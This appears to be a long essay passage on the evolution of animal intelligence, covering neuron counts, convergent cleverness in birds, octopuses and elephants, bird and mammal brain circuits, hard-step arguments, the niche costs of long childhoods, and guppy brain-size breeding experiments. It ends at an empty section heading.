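The shifts at the origin of birds and mammals may have had a common cause. Kverková and colleagues suggest that reptiles, which survive by saving energy, can't spare the energy for many neurons. Warm-blooded animals use much more energy overall, so extra neurons raise their total by a smaller percentage. The naked mole-rat fits this idea. It is a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its body temperature, and the density of neurons in its forebrain is close to a reptile's.

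Caspar and colleagues object that many extinct animals seem to have been warm-blooded without evolving large brains. Some lineages of predatory dinosaurs kept small brains for about 150 million years. This counts against the idea that warm blood reliably produces large brains, but warm blood could still be a precondition for them.

### Elephants and pilot whales

Elephants have more neurons than humans, but the extra ones are all in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one male African elephant, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. They conclude that cortical neurons are the ones that matter for intelligence, and suggest that the extra neurons in the cerebellum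 help to control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls.

The conclusion is plausible, but the paper starts from the group's earlier proposal that intelligence increases with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. Elephants have three times as many of these neurons as humans. That count refuted one version of the hypothesis, and the group kept the version that survived. This is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it means the elephant is not an independent test of that version.

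In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used stereology to study ten long-finned pilot whales. They counted neurons only in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. They found about 31 million neurons per cubic centimetre in a volume of 1,209 cubic centimetres, or 37.2 billion in all, almost twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why humans are cleverer than whales.

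Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale, based on counts from hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then tested the prediction on a related species. They applied the isotropic fractionator to half the brain of one minke whale and doubled the result, estimating 57.5 billion neurons in the whole brain and 3.2 billion in the cortex. An earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion in the minke's cortex.

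The table combines the three groups' figures. Its last column divides the cortical neurons by the mass of the whole brain.

| | Brain mass | Cortical neurons | Cortical neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion | 19 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | 14 million |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
| Minke whale (liquid count) | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
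| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Pilot whale (slice count) | 3,608 g | 37.2 billion | 10 million |

If the pilot whale figure is right, whales have almost as many cortical neurons per gram of brain as humans do. They would then be a third lineage that escaped the usual mammalian pattern, and the link between cortical neurons and intelligence would be in serious doubt.

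Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high whale counts to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, using 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per pilot whale. But sparse sampling alone should make some estimates too high and others too low, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons.

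Uneven packing doesn't explain the gap for the minke either. The older total implies an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, but the densest piece in the new count had only 4,510. At least one of the methods probably gives results that are consistently too high or too low. The liquid count could be too low if the antibody marks whale neurons poorly. The missing 10 billion neurons would then have been counted among the cortex's 133 billion other cells, where they would be hard to notice.

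The low count still seems more likely to be right, because the minke count closely matched a prediction made beforehand. Caspar and colleagues, who had cited the high whale counts against Herculano-Houzel, withdrew that argument after the new result. But the evidence is one whale of a different species, counted by the group whose hypothesis the high figures threatened. Counting the same pilot whale brain by both methods would be a much better test.

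Neurons may also differ in what they can do. The cortical neurons of minke whales have shorter branches and fewer contact points for incoming signals than those of giraffes. If whales turn out to have 37 billion cortical neurons, such differences might explain why they aren't cleverer than we are, but then neuron counts alone couldn't predict intelligence.

More generally, the effects of neuron numbers are hard to separate from those of body size. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, and about 90 per cent among primates. Some of the extra neurons in large animals may simply serve their larger bodies. Few studies have directly tested whether neuron numbers predict intelligence, but one study of wild birds found that they help to predict how often a species invents new ways to feed. Results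 within species are mixed, with some support from guppies bred for different brain sizes and none from laboratory mice. The number of pallial neurons is probably one of the main factors in general intelligence, but the evidence doesn't justify using it as a measure of intelligence.

### Estimating neurons from a dinosaur's skull

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel extended the method to extinct animals. She estimated dinosaurs' forebrain neuron counts from casts of the inside of their skulls, and argued that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important features of its cognition with monkeys and apes. *How smart was T. rex?* (Caspar and colleagues, 2024), a reply to her work, calls neuron counts "flawed proxies" for this purpose.

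Estimating a dinosaur's neuron count requires guessing how much of the skull cavity the brain filled (in crocodilians it fills only part) and whether the neurons were packed like a bird's or like a reptile's. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three, the highest estimate would be nine times the lowest, a bigger gap than the one between the neuron counts of a baboon's cortex and a human's. Jensen and colleagues dispute much of what Caspar's group says about dinosaurs, but agree that nobody can reliably estimate the animals' neuron counts.

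Brain volume is a safer guide to neuron counts in human ancestors than in *T. rex*. Chimpanzees and humans both follow the primate rule, so *Homo erectus*, which is more closely related to us than chimpanzees are, almost certainly did too. The closest living relatives of *T. rex* are birds and crocodilians, which have very different numbers of neurons for their body size.

### A limit passed more than once

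At least two lineages, the core land birds and the anthropoid primates, got past the limit on neuron packing that holds back most mammals. The birds are more informative because their shift isn't subject to the observation selection effect. With two known cases in 300 million years, such shifts are still rare, but they aren't one-in-a-billion accidents.

Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Monkeys have the same scaling rule as we do, so the change came tens of millions of years before the first upright apes. A rhesus monkey shares the rule but has only 1.7 billion cortical neurons. The change may well have been necessary for human intelligence, but it can't be what set our ancestors apart from other primates. Our ancestors went from an ape's 6 or 7 billion cortical neurons to our 16 billion mostly by growing a larger brain of the same type, whatever genetic changes made that possible.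 Growing a larger brain required more food and more help with their young.

Bird brains are densely packed with neurons but small. A parrot with a human-sized brain would have at least as many neurons as we do if the rule held at that size, but it couldn't fly. Flight can't be the only obstacle, though, because the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, still has a brain of ordinary parrot size.

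## Clever animals in separate lineages and what convergence proves

The densely packed neurons of parrots and songbirds are only indirect evidence of intelligence. Behaviour is more direct evidence, and several animals only distantly related to primates can solve problems that are new to them. If the last common ancestor of two such animals was a simple creature, they probably became clever separately. Biologists call this convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked.

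Impressive behavior in the wild is hard to interpret because an inherited routine, such as a spider building its web, can look clever. In an experiment, researchers can give an animal a problem its ancestors never faced and then change one detail at a time.

### Crows and parrots

The last common ancestor of birds and humans lived about 320 million years ago. In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops pebbles into a jug until the water rises high enough to drink. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues gave a version of this task to six wild-caught New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild. The crows already knew how to drop stones into a tube. Food floated out of reach in a tube of water, and they had to choose between two tubes or two kinds of object.

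They dropped stones into water rather than sand, and into the tube with the higher water level. They preferred objects that sank to ones that floated, and solid objects to hollow ones. But they didn't prefer a narrow tube to a wide one, although each stone raises the water more in a narrow tube. They also failed when the food was in a tube too thin for stones and they had to drop stones into a neighbouring tube, whose connection to the first was hidden.

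Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind argued in 2017 that trial and error explains such results. Each correct stone brings the food visibly closer, which rewards the bird for its choice, and birds in these experiments tend to improve with practice. Trial and error probably accounts for part of the crows' success, but the hidden connection gave them the same feedback and they didn't learn from it. They seem to have had some expectations about how stones and water behave, which helped in the ordinary tubes and misled them in the trick one.

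One of the best experiments on parrots tested the kea, a mountain species from New Zealand. In 2020 Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor taught six kea that a black token earned food and an orange one earned nothing. An experimenter then took a token from each of two transparent jars, keeping one hidden in each hand, and the bird chose a hand. The kea favoured the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when the other jar had as many or more black ones in total. When a barrier across each jar put the lower tokens out of reach, they based their choice on the tokens above it. After watching one person repeatedly pick black tokens from a jar with few of them, they preferred that person's hand when both jars held the same mixture.

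This is close to general intelligence, because the birds combined a judgement about proportions with what they knew about barriers and people. The main weakness is the sample of six captive birds from one wildlife park.

Crows and parrots aren't fully separate cases, since they share the core land birds' shift to densely packed neurons. But they evolved large brains in different ways. According to American Scientist's *Bird Brain Evolution* (2021), parrots' bodies shrank quickly while their brains stayed relatively large. In the crow family, both bodies and brains grew, but brains grew faster.

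### Octopuses

Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived well over 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal. Octopuses have about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms, so their nervous systems are laid out very differently from ours.

Jonas Richter and colleagues published a puzzle experiment with seven octopuses in 2016. Each animal first learned to open an L-shaped container with food inside. It then had to get the container through a tight hole in a clear partition by pulling, pushing and letting go. Once an octopus could do this reliably, the researchers changed the container's orientation, then replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, then varied the container's position at random. Each change slowed the octopuses down at first, but all seven mastered every version. They adapted through practice, and the result doesn't show that they pictured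 the solution in advance.

An earlier result is more surprising but also more disputed. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, and let untrained octopuses watch four times. When tested alone, the watchers usually chose the same colour of ball, and they learned this faster than the trained octopuses had through rewards. Octopuses mostly live alone, so few people expected them to learn from one another. But the watchers may not have understood what they saw, because watching another octopus attack a ball may simply make that ball more interesting.

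### Elephants and dolphins

Humans last shared an ancestor with elephants and with whales roughly 90 to 100 million years ago, and in both cases it was a small mammal with a small brain.

In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested twelve Asian elephants in pairs. A table with food on it stood out of reach, with a single rope running around it and one end lying in front of each elephant. The table slid towards them only if both pulled, because the rope came loose if one pulled alone. When the researchers released one elephant before its partner, it learned to wait up to 45 seconds for the other to arrive. An elephant could do that by following the simple rule "pull when someone is beside you", so the researchers also ran trials in which the partner was present but couldn't reach its end of the rope. In those trials the elephants mostly gave up pulling. One young female found that she could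 stand on her end of the rope and let her partner do all the pulling.

Elephants have also failed tests that look easier. Moti Nissani trained elephants to take the lid off a bucket to get food. When he then put the lid on the ground beside the open bucket, many of them still moved the lid before reaching for the food. They had apparently learned a sequence of actions without understanding why it worked.

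Among toothed whales, bottlenose dolphins have the longest experimental record. In the 1980s Louis Herman and colleagues taught two of them artificial languages, one made of gestures and the other of sounds. The order of the signals determined the instruction, such as whether to take a hoop to a pipe or a pipe to a hoop. The dolphins often followed new combinations correctly the first time. They could not have done this just by memorising whole commands, but a rule about which position names the destination would have been enough. Results from two intensively trained animals are also weak evidence about the species.

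These experiments show flexible learning about unfamiliar problems in crows, octopuses and elephants, which belong to three branches of the animal family tree besides the primates. We can't use them to rank the three animals, because the tasks have to suit such different bodies.

### Did birds and mammals inherit their intelligence?

Neurons are arranged in six layers in a mammal's neocortex and in clusters in a bird's pallium, but the two regions contain a similar circuit. One group of neurons receives signals from the senses through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. It passes them to a second group, which combines them, and a third group sends the results out of the region. Some researchers think birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. Others think it evolved separately, because it grows from different parts of the embryo in birds and mammals.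 Three studies published in Science in 2025 compared chickens with other animals to test these explanations.

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) examines how chicks, mice and geckos build the circuit. Amniotes are the group containing mammals, birds and reptiles. The researchers injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells take into their DNA. The chemical stays in neurons born around that time, so the researchers could later work out which parts of the circuit formed first.

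In the chick's main sensory circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The chick's circuit also grows from a lower region of the embryonic pallium, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas concerned with smell. Birds have a second, upper circuit, which forms in a third order. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude from these differences that the bird and mammal circuits probably evolved separately. They contrast these circuits with the cerebellum, which forms in the same order in several amniote species.

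The argument assumes that an inherited circuit keeps its inherited way of developing. Selection might instead have preserved the finished circuit while the way embryos built it gradually changed. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't definitively rule this out, but they think separate evolution is the simpler explanation. The gecko evidence complicates that explanation. Geckos' lower circuit forms like the chick's, but their upper one forms like the mammalian neocortex, which would be easy to explain if geckos and mammals had inherited the same developmental sequence.

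*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the second study, compared cell types in chickens, mice and lizards by which genes were active in them. The chicken data came from 91,829 adult cells and 142,429 embryonic ones. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, were much the same in all three animals. So were the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Elsewhere in the pallium, the excitatory neurons had diverged considerably.

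Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within the chicken brain. Cells in its upper and lower circuits start out clearly different in the embryo, but by adulthood several types are almost indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that the cells' gene activity becomes alike because they do similar jobs and receive many more sensory signals after hatching. If cells can converge this way within one brain, then similar gene activity in an adult bird and an adult mouse doesn't prove that both inherited the cells from a common ancestor.

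Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, studied enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell switches on. They trained neural networks to identify a cell's type from the DNA sequences accessible in it. Networks trained only on mouse or human DNA correctly sorted chicken sequences into broad cell types. When tested in mice, the mouse and chicken versions of one enhancer switched on a fluorescent marker in the same part of the brain. As in the second study, the inhibitory neurons matched well and the excitatory ones varied. The preprint also matched neurons from the upper layers of the neocortex with neurons from the bird's two sensory circuits, but that match does not appear in the abstract of the published version.

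All three groups agree that birds and mammals share their inhibitory neurons, and that excitatory neurons in the bird's mesopallium, a region between the two circuits, resemble some in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. They differ over what these resemblances mean. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the mesopallium and those deep-layer neurons may share an ancestor, and regard the input cells of the bird's upper circuit as counterparts of cells in the middle layers of the neocortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count cells as inherited from a common ancestor only if they also develop in equivalent places and times. Otherwise, they call the resemblance convergence. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions, and more data on gene activity won't settle that part.

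Researchers also disagree about whether birds have a counterpart to intermediate progenitors, the dividing cells that increase the number of neurons in the mammalian neocortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear counterpart in chick embryos. Zaremba and colleagues did find one, and concluded that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had such cells, although they seem to divide less in birds.

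In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a co-author of the circuit study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison may be even better than he intended, because birds and bats inherited the bones of the forelimb from a common ancestor that couldn't fly, and each turned them into wings. Birds and mammals likewise inherited many kinds of neuron, whether or not they also inherited the circuit. All three studies used chickens, which share the basic bird brain with crows but not a crow's abilities. So even if the whole circuit was inherited, crows' cleverness evolved later and separately from ours.

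### Matching birds and monkeys by neuron count

If brains with such different layouts work equally well, evolution had more than one workable design to find. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tested this by comparing birds and monkeys with similar total numbers of neurons. It paired the squirrel monkey (3.2 billion) with the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion), and the owl monkey (1.5 billion) with the grey parrot (1.6 billion).

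Few psychologists have given birds and primates the same tests, so the researchers used reports of behaviour in the wild. They wrote descriptions of each animal's behaviour, removing where they could any details that revealed whether it was a bird or a monkey, and asked 83 people to judge how intelligent the behaviour was. Participants also rated how much each kind of behaviour, such as tool use, has to do with intelligence, and the researchers used those ratings to weight each kind in the total score. The larger-brained animals scored higher than the smaller-brained ones, mainly because only they had used tools in the wild. Neither birds nor monkeys scored higher than the other group.

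The researchers cite studies of people to defend their use of untrained judges. Spouses' ratings of each other's intelligence correlate with test scores at about 0.6, and strangers' ratings after a short video at 0.38. But the judges in those studies were rating their own species, and there were too few test results for these four animals to check the ratings against.

Reports from the wild can miss much of an animal's intelligence. The grey parrot scored poorly in the survey, partly because it lacked reports of tool use in the wild. Yet the most famous subject in research on bird intelligence was a grey parrot called Alex. According to American Scientist, he learned to count and to combine more than 100 words into phrases and questions.

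The tie between birds and monkeys is also ambiguous. Parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than monkeys do, so matching the animals by total neurons gave the parrots more pallial neurons. If pallial neurons matter most for intelligence, the monkeys did equally well with fewer of them. The survey included only two birds and two monkeys, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. It is weak evidence that primate brains have no large advantage in design.

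### What repeated evolution makes unlikely

Because of the observation selection effect, the existence of human intelligence is only weak evidence about how likely it was to evolve. The cleverness of octopuses and crows is stronger evidence, because people could have evolved on a planet where every other animal was as simple as a snail.

A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence from convergence is. Suppose that 30 lineages with nervous systems, not counting ours, had a comparable chance of becoming about as clever as a crow. The number is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Three or more would succeed about 59 per cent of the time if each had a 1 in 10 chance, but only about 4 times in a million if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. We have three such cases (birds, octopuses, and elephants and whales taken together), so it is hard to believe that the chance for each lineage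 was very small.

Shulman draws a similar conclusion. Octopuses and vertebrates diverged around or before the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appear in the fossil record, so he argues that getting from simple animals to this level of intelligence required no hard step much later than that. But the calculation treats the lineages as independent, even though they all inherited neurons from the same ancestor. He therefore sees three possibilities.

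*Human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve.* On this reading, the gap between a crow and a person is the same kind of gap as the one between a worm and a crow. Some lineage had to cross it first, and others might have followed given more time or a more suitable way of life.

*A hard step lies between clever animals and humans.* On this view, evolution readily produces animals as clever as crows and octopuses but almost never goes further. Philosophy Now's two ceilings are a version of this view. The lower ceiling allows for any number of clever animals, so convergence doesn't count against the view.

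*The common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend.* Perhaps most nervous systems that could evolve don't work well at large sizes, and our ancestor's was a lucky exception more than 500 million years ago. Later animals would all have inherited this advantage, so the fact that several lineages became clever wouldn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve from scratch. We would also see this luck in our own history however rare it was, because planets without it would have no clever animals and no observers.

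The last two can both be true. But octopuses have neither the pallium nor the rest of the vertebrate brain layout, so the lucky feature can't have been any part of that. It would have to be something that a worm-like animal could already have had, such as the chemistry of neurons or the way connections between them change with experience.

Shulman suggests that early hard steps matter less to engineers trying to build intelligent machines, partly because they can study the nervous systems of living animals. A late hard step would be more worrying, because a machine as capable as a crow might still lack whatever was hard to evolve.

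### Have the other clever animals stopped?

Convergence can also suggest that human-level intelligence was hard to evolve. Several lineages became clever independently, but only one reached human intelligence. If the others stopped at about the same level, a common obstacle probably held them back.

Nobody has shown, however, that these animals all reached the same level of intelligence and stopped there. Crows, octopuses and elephants succeed and fail at different tasks, and they face different obstacles to becoming smarter. A bird has to be light enough to fly, most octopuses live only a year or two, and a dolphin has no hands. It would be surprising if a single limit on brain design explained why all of these animals stopped where they did.

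The first species to develop science will be ahead of every other species, even if several are on their way to developing it. The human brain tripled in size in about 3 million years, less than one per cent of the time since our ancestors split from those of octopuses. If several lineages were slowly becoming more intelligent, two of them would be unlikely to develop science within the same few million years.

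That reply works less well for toothed whales. Lori Marino and colleagues measured fossil skulls and dated the last major increase in toothed whales' relative brain size to about 15 million years ago, in the group that includes dolphins. That group has since had five times as long as our ancestors needed to triple their brain size, so it looks more like a lineage that has stopped than one that is on its way. Life in the sea could explain this, since a dolphin can't make a fire or carry a set of tools, but a limit in the brain could also explain it.

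Fossils of other lineages would help to distinguish between the readings. If brains in the crow family had grown steadily for millions of years, that would favour the view that human intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. A long plateau would fit either a hard step or a way of life in which more intelligence brings no advantage. To tell those apart, researchers would need a lineage that had moved into a more demanding way of life, or a breeding experiment. If animals bred for flexible learning kept improving over hundreds of generations, any barrier within the brain would have to lie beyond the level they had reached. If they stopped improving early despite plenty of food and safety, the obstacle would more likely be in the brain. Crows and parrots breed too slowly for such an experiment to be practical, and faster-breeding animals start much further from human intelligence.

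The idea of a lucky ancestor is the hardest to test, because almost every animal with a brain descends from that ancestor. Comb jellies, which are drifting sea animals, may have evolved neurons separately, although biologists still dispute this. None is clever, but intelligence would be of little use in their simple lives. A clever animal whose neurons evolved separately would be strong evidence against the idea, but nobody has found one.

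## Why greater intelligence pays only in some niches

The niche view explains why most lineages stopped short of human intelligence without assuming any barrier in the brain. Natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits. If slightly cleverer crows raise fewer chicks than their neighbours, their genes become rarer, even if their descendants would have reached human intelligence a million years later. Each increase in brain size has to help animals raise surviving young at least as much as it hinders them. In most ways of life, further increases soon hinder more than they help, and a lineage can then stay at one level of intelligence for tens of millions of years, although workable designs for a cleverer animal may be only a few mutations away.

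### When inherited behaviour does better

Branwen bases his version on the theory that a clever brain searches through a huge number of small programs, each of which solves a particular problem, and has no master method. Given enough generations, evolution could write into the genes any program small enough for one animal to learn, so its descendants wouldn't have to search for it.

Suppose an animal lives for 100 days and needs 20 of them to learn which insects are safe to eat. If it eats no insects while learning, it gets 80 per cent of the insect food it could have had. A rival that inherits an answer gets all of that food where the answer is right and none where it is wrong. Learners do better on average only if the inherited answer is wrong in more than a fifth of the places where the animals live. Learners also have a larger brain to feed, so the inherited answer would have to be wrong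 even more often.

Learning is most useful when facts change between generations but stay the same long enough for an animal to use them. Nutcrackers, which belong to the crow family, bury seeds in thousands of places each autumn. A bird can't inherit knowledge of where this year's seeds are, so it has to learn the locations itself.

Branwen's argument works well for spiders and mayflies but less well for crows and parrots, which already depend heavily on learning. To explain why these birds didn't evolve to depend on it even more, proponents of the niche view have to show that the disadvantages of additional learning would outweigh its benefits.

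### The price of a long childhood

One drawback is the risk of dying before the learning is any use. In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman gives the example of a small animal that has an even chance of dying every few months. He puts the disadvantage of a thirty-month childhood, compared with a three-month one, at a factor of 1,024, which counts ten halvings, one for every three months from birth. But an animal with a short childhood also has to survive its three months, so the longer childhood adds only 27 months, or nine halvings. Of 512 animals that survive the first three months, only one survives to thirty months. To break even, it would need to have 512 times as many young as an animal with the short childhood.

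The result depends heavily on the death rate. If half the animals die in every period of length h, the share surviving an extra time t is (1/2)^(t/h). For an extra 27 months of childhood, this gives:

| Time in which half the animals die | Share surviving the extra 27 months | Increase in young needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 512 times |
| 1 year | 21% | 4.8 times |
| 3 years | 59% | 1.7 times |
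| 10 years | 86% | 1.2 times |

A childhood that would wipe out a population of mice might therefore suit an ape. The calculation leaves out the disadvantage of breeding later, and it assumes that what animals learn in childhood benefits them only as adults. It also holds the death rate fixed, although cleverness may lower it by helping an animal find new food when the usual food runs out. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link larger brains to longer lives in mammals, birds and amphibians, and one study of whales and dolphins that found the opposite.

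Shulman thinks humans entered a niche where the benefits of intelligence reinforced one another. With language and technology, children could learn from others what they would never have discovered alone, so a larger brain helped them more than it would have helped another ape. Better hunting and cooked food then supplied the energy for still larger brains. He adds that humans became more motivated to learn. They copy one another more than other primates do, and they keep playing as adults.

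### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparing species can't show directly what a larger brain does for an animal, because species differ in so many other ways. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, changed brain size within one species of small fish.

*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes how researchers bred guppies for large and small brains, starting with three groups of 75 pairs. After each pair had bred, the researchers killed the parents, weighed their brains and compared the weights with those expected for fish of that body size. Young from the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size founded the large-brained lines, and young from the quarter with the smallest founded the small-brained lines. After two generations of selection, the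 brains of the two kinds of line differed by 9.0 per cent in females and 7.7 per cent in males. In a sample of 36 males from the fourth generation, the difference was 13.8 per cent.

Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at learning a task that involved telling numbers apart. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer young. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

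According to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, such a fast response indicates that the starting population already had the genetic variants for different brain sizes. If half of the 9 per cent difference came from growth in the large-brained lines, a brain growing at that pace would triple in about 50 generations, while our ancestors' brains took roughly 100,000 generations to triple. The guppies could not have kept this up, because selection uses up the existing variants and the disadvantages of a larger brain increase. But guppy brains evidently hadn't stayed at their usual size for lack of suitable mutations.

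The evidence that larger brains made the fish cleverer is less clear. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that interpretation of the number test, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) later found in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* that large-brained males learned a route through a maze faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* describes an experiment in which the fish chose between two colours and the researchers repeatedly switched which one earned the reward. That task is closer to a test of general intelligence than learning one route through one maze, because an animal can improve by noticing that the rule keeps changing.

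Even within one species, the benefit depends on how the animal lives. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports an experiment in which large-brained female guppies survived predators better than small-brained females, but large-brained males had no such advantage. Male guppies are brightly coloured, so predators may spot them too easily for greater intelligence to help much. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, who co-proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, warned against extending the guppy results to other animals and asked for similar experiments in mice.

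### A model of the human niche

Researchers can't run breeding experiments on australopithecines, so they have to use models to study which parts of the human way of life favoured larger brains. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) modelled a female who divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain learns and stores skills, which she uses to obtain energy for further growth. They then looked for the growth pattern that would leave the most descendants, so that no rare mutant with a different pattern could spread.

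In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female faces four kinds of challenge. She may have to get food from nature by herself (ecological) or with a partner of her own age (cooperative). She may also have to compete against another individual (between individuals) or join a partner in competing against another pair (between groups). They tried different mixtures of these challenges and compared the resulting adults with real ones. The mixture that best matched modern humans was about 60 per cent ecological, 30 per cent cooperative, 10 per cent between groups and almost none between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with 1.31 kg in real women.

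The 60/30/10 split describes how often the female meets each kind of challenge, so it doesn't mean that cooperation caused 30 per cent of the brain's growth. In the best-fitting mixture, cooperation makes her brain smaller, because she can rely on her partner's skills and develop less skill of her own. Naked mole-rats fit this pattern, since they are the most specialised cooperative breeders among the mole-rats and have the smallest brains for their body size. Shared care of children, which may have raised the grey ceiling, is a different kind of cooperation, because the helpers feed the young and the young don't have to help in return.

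Human-sized brains also evolve in the model only if young people keep gaining a good deal from each new skill. If these gains fall off sharply, ecological challenges alone produce a brain about the size of a late *Homo erectus*'s. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the gains high, because a child who can learn from a whole community takes longer to run out of useful things to learn, but they did not include culture in the model.

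The model has only females, a constant death rate and an environment that never changes. It has 26 parameters, of which 13 come from measurements and four describe the mixture of challenges. González-Forero and Gardner chose the other nine from plausible ranges so that the model matched human growth when all challenges were ecological. This biases the model toward the ecological explanation, which makes its weak results for social challenges less convincing.

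In a later model, presented in González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), brains evolve to human size without direct selection for brain size, because they are genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development. That correlation arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging ecology and, apparently, cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people improve over generations. If the model is right, the expansion of the human brain still depended on a niche, but selection may not have directly favored greater intelligence.

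### The short lives of octopuses

Octopuses are a problem for any version of the niche view that requires a long childhood or a rich social life, because most live short, solitary lives and grow up without parents. In *Grow Smart and Die Young*, Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) trace the combination of intelligence and a short life to the loss of their ancestors' external shell. Losing the shell left the animals more exposed to predators, which prevented slow lives from evolving, but it also let them move into new and more challenging niches where intelligence was useful.

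Nautiluses, distant relatives that kept their shells, fit this account. They can live for about 20 years and have simpler brains. But this is only one comparison, and the lineages separated hundreds of millions of years ago, so many other differences between them could explain the pattern.

Octopuses are consistent with the mortality calculation, because it depends on how long an animal must survive before learning benefits it. A young octopus feeds itself from the start. If it discovers how to open a crab, it can eat better the next day, so it never has to survive 27 months of learning before seeing any benefit.

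A longer life should still make learning more valuable, other things being equal. Some cold-water and deep-sea octopuses live for an estimated 7 to 10 years, according to *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*. Yet Basava and colleagues found that deep-sea cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, tend to have smaller brains for their body size. The deep sea has less food and fewer species, so intelligence may bring too little benefit there, even to an animal with plenty of time to learn.

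Basava and colleagues tested predictions from a mathematical model against data on 79 species. In the model, larger brains have drawbacks but hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or reproduce. For animals that learn alone, the model predicts larger brains in habitats where food is rich but takes skill to get, and no benefit from living in groups. Species living on or near the seafloor did have larger brains than those in open water, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. The estimated effect was two-thirds as strong as that of body size. Species that live in groups had slightly smaller brains, though the data were also consistent with no difference. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that life on the seafloor caused brains to grow.

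### Brains that shrank

If brain size reflects a balance of costs and benefits, brains should shrink when a lineage moves into an easier niche. One example is *Myotragus*, an extinct goat-like animal that lived on Mallorca and Menorca for millions of years without predators. In 2004 Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà reported that its brain was about half the size of those of comparable mainland animals. Its eyes had shrunk too, so part of the loss may have been in the ability to watch for danger rather than in intelligence. Domestic pigs, sheep and dogs also have smaller brains than their wild relatives of the same size. People feed and protect them but have also bred them to be tame, so they are a less straightforward test.

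A small brain was still good enough for some of our close relatives long after other human lineages had evolved much larger ones. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago and made tools with a brain of around 430 cc. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, its brain had shrunk by roughly half. Others think its ancestors already had small brains. *Homo naledi*, whose ancestry is also uncertain, lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, with a brain of 465 to 610 cc. Both species got by with small brains even if neither brain had shrunk.

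These cases show that large brains are enough of a burden for selection to shrink them when they stop being useful. The cases don't rule out a complexity ceiling, which would stop brains from growing but not from shrinking.

### Why human brains stopped growing

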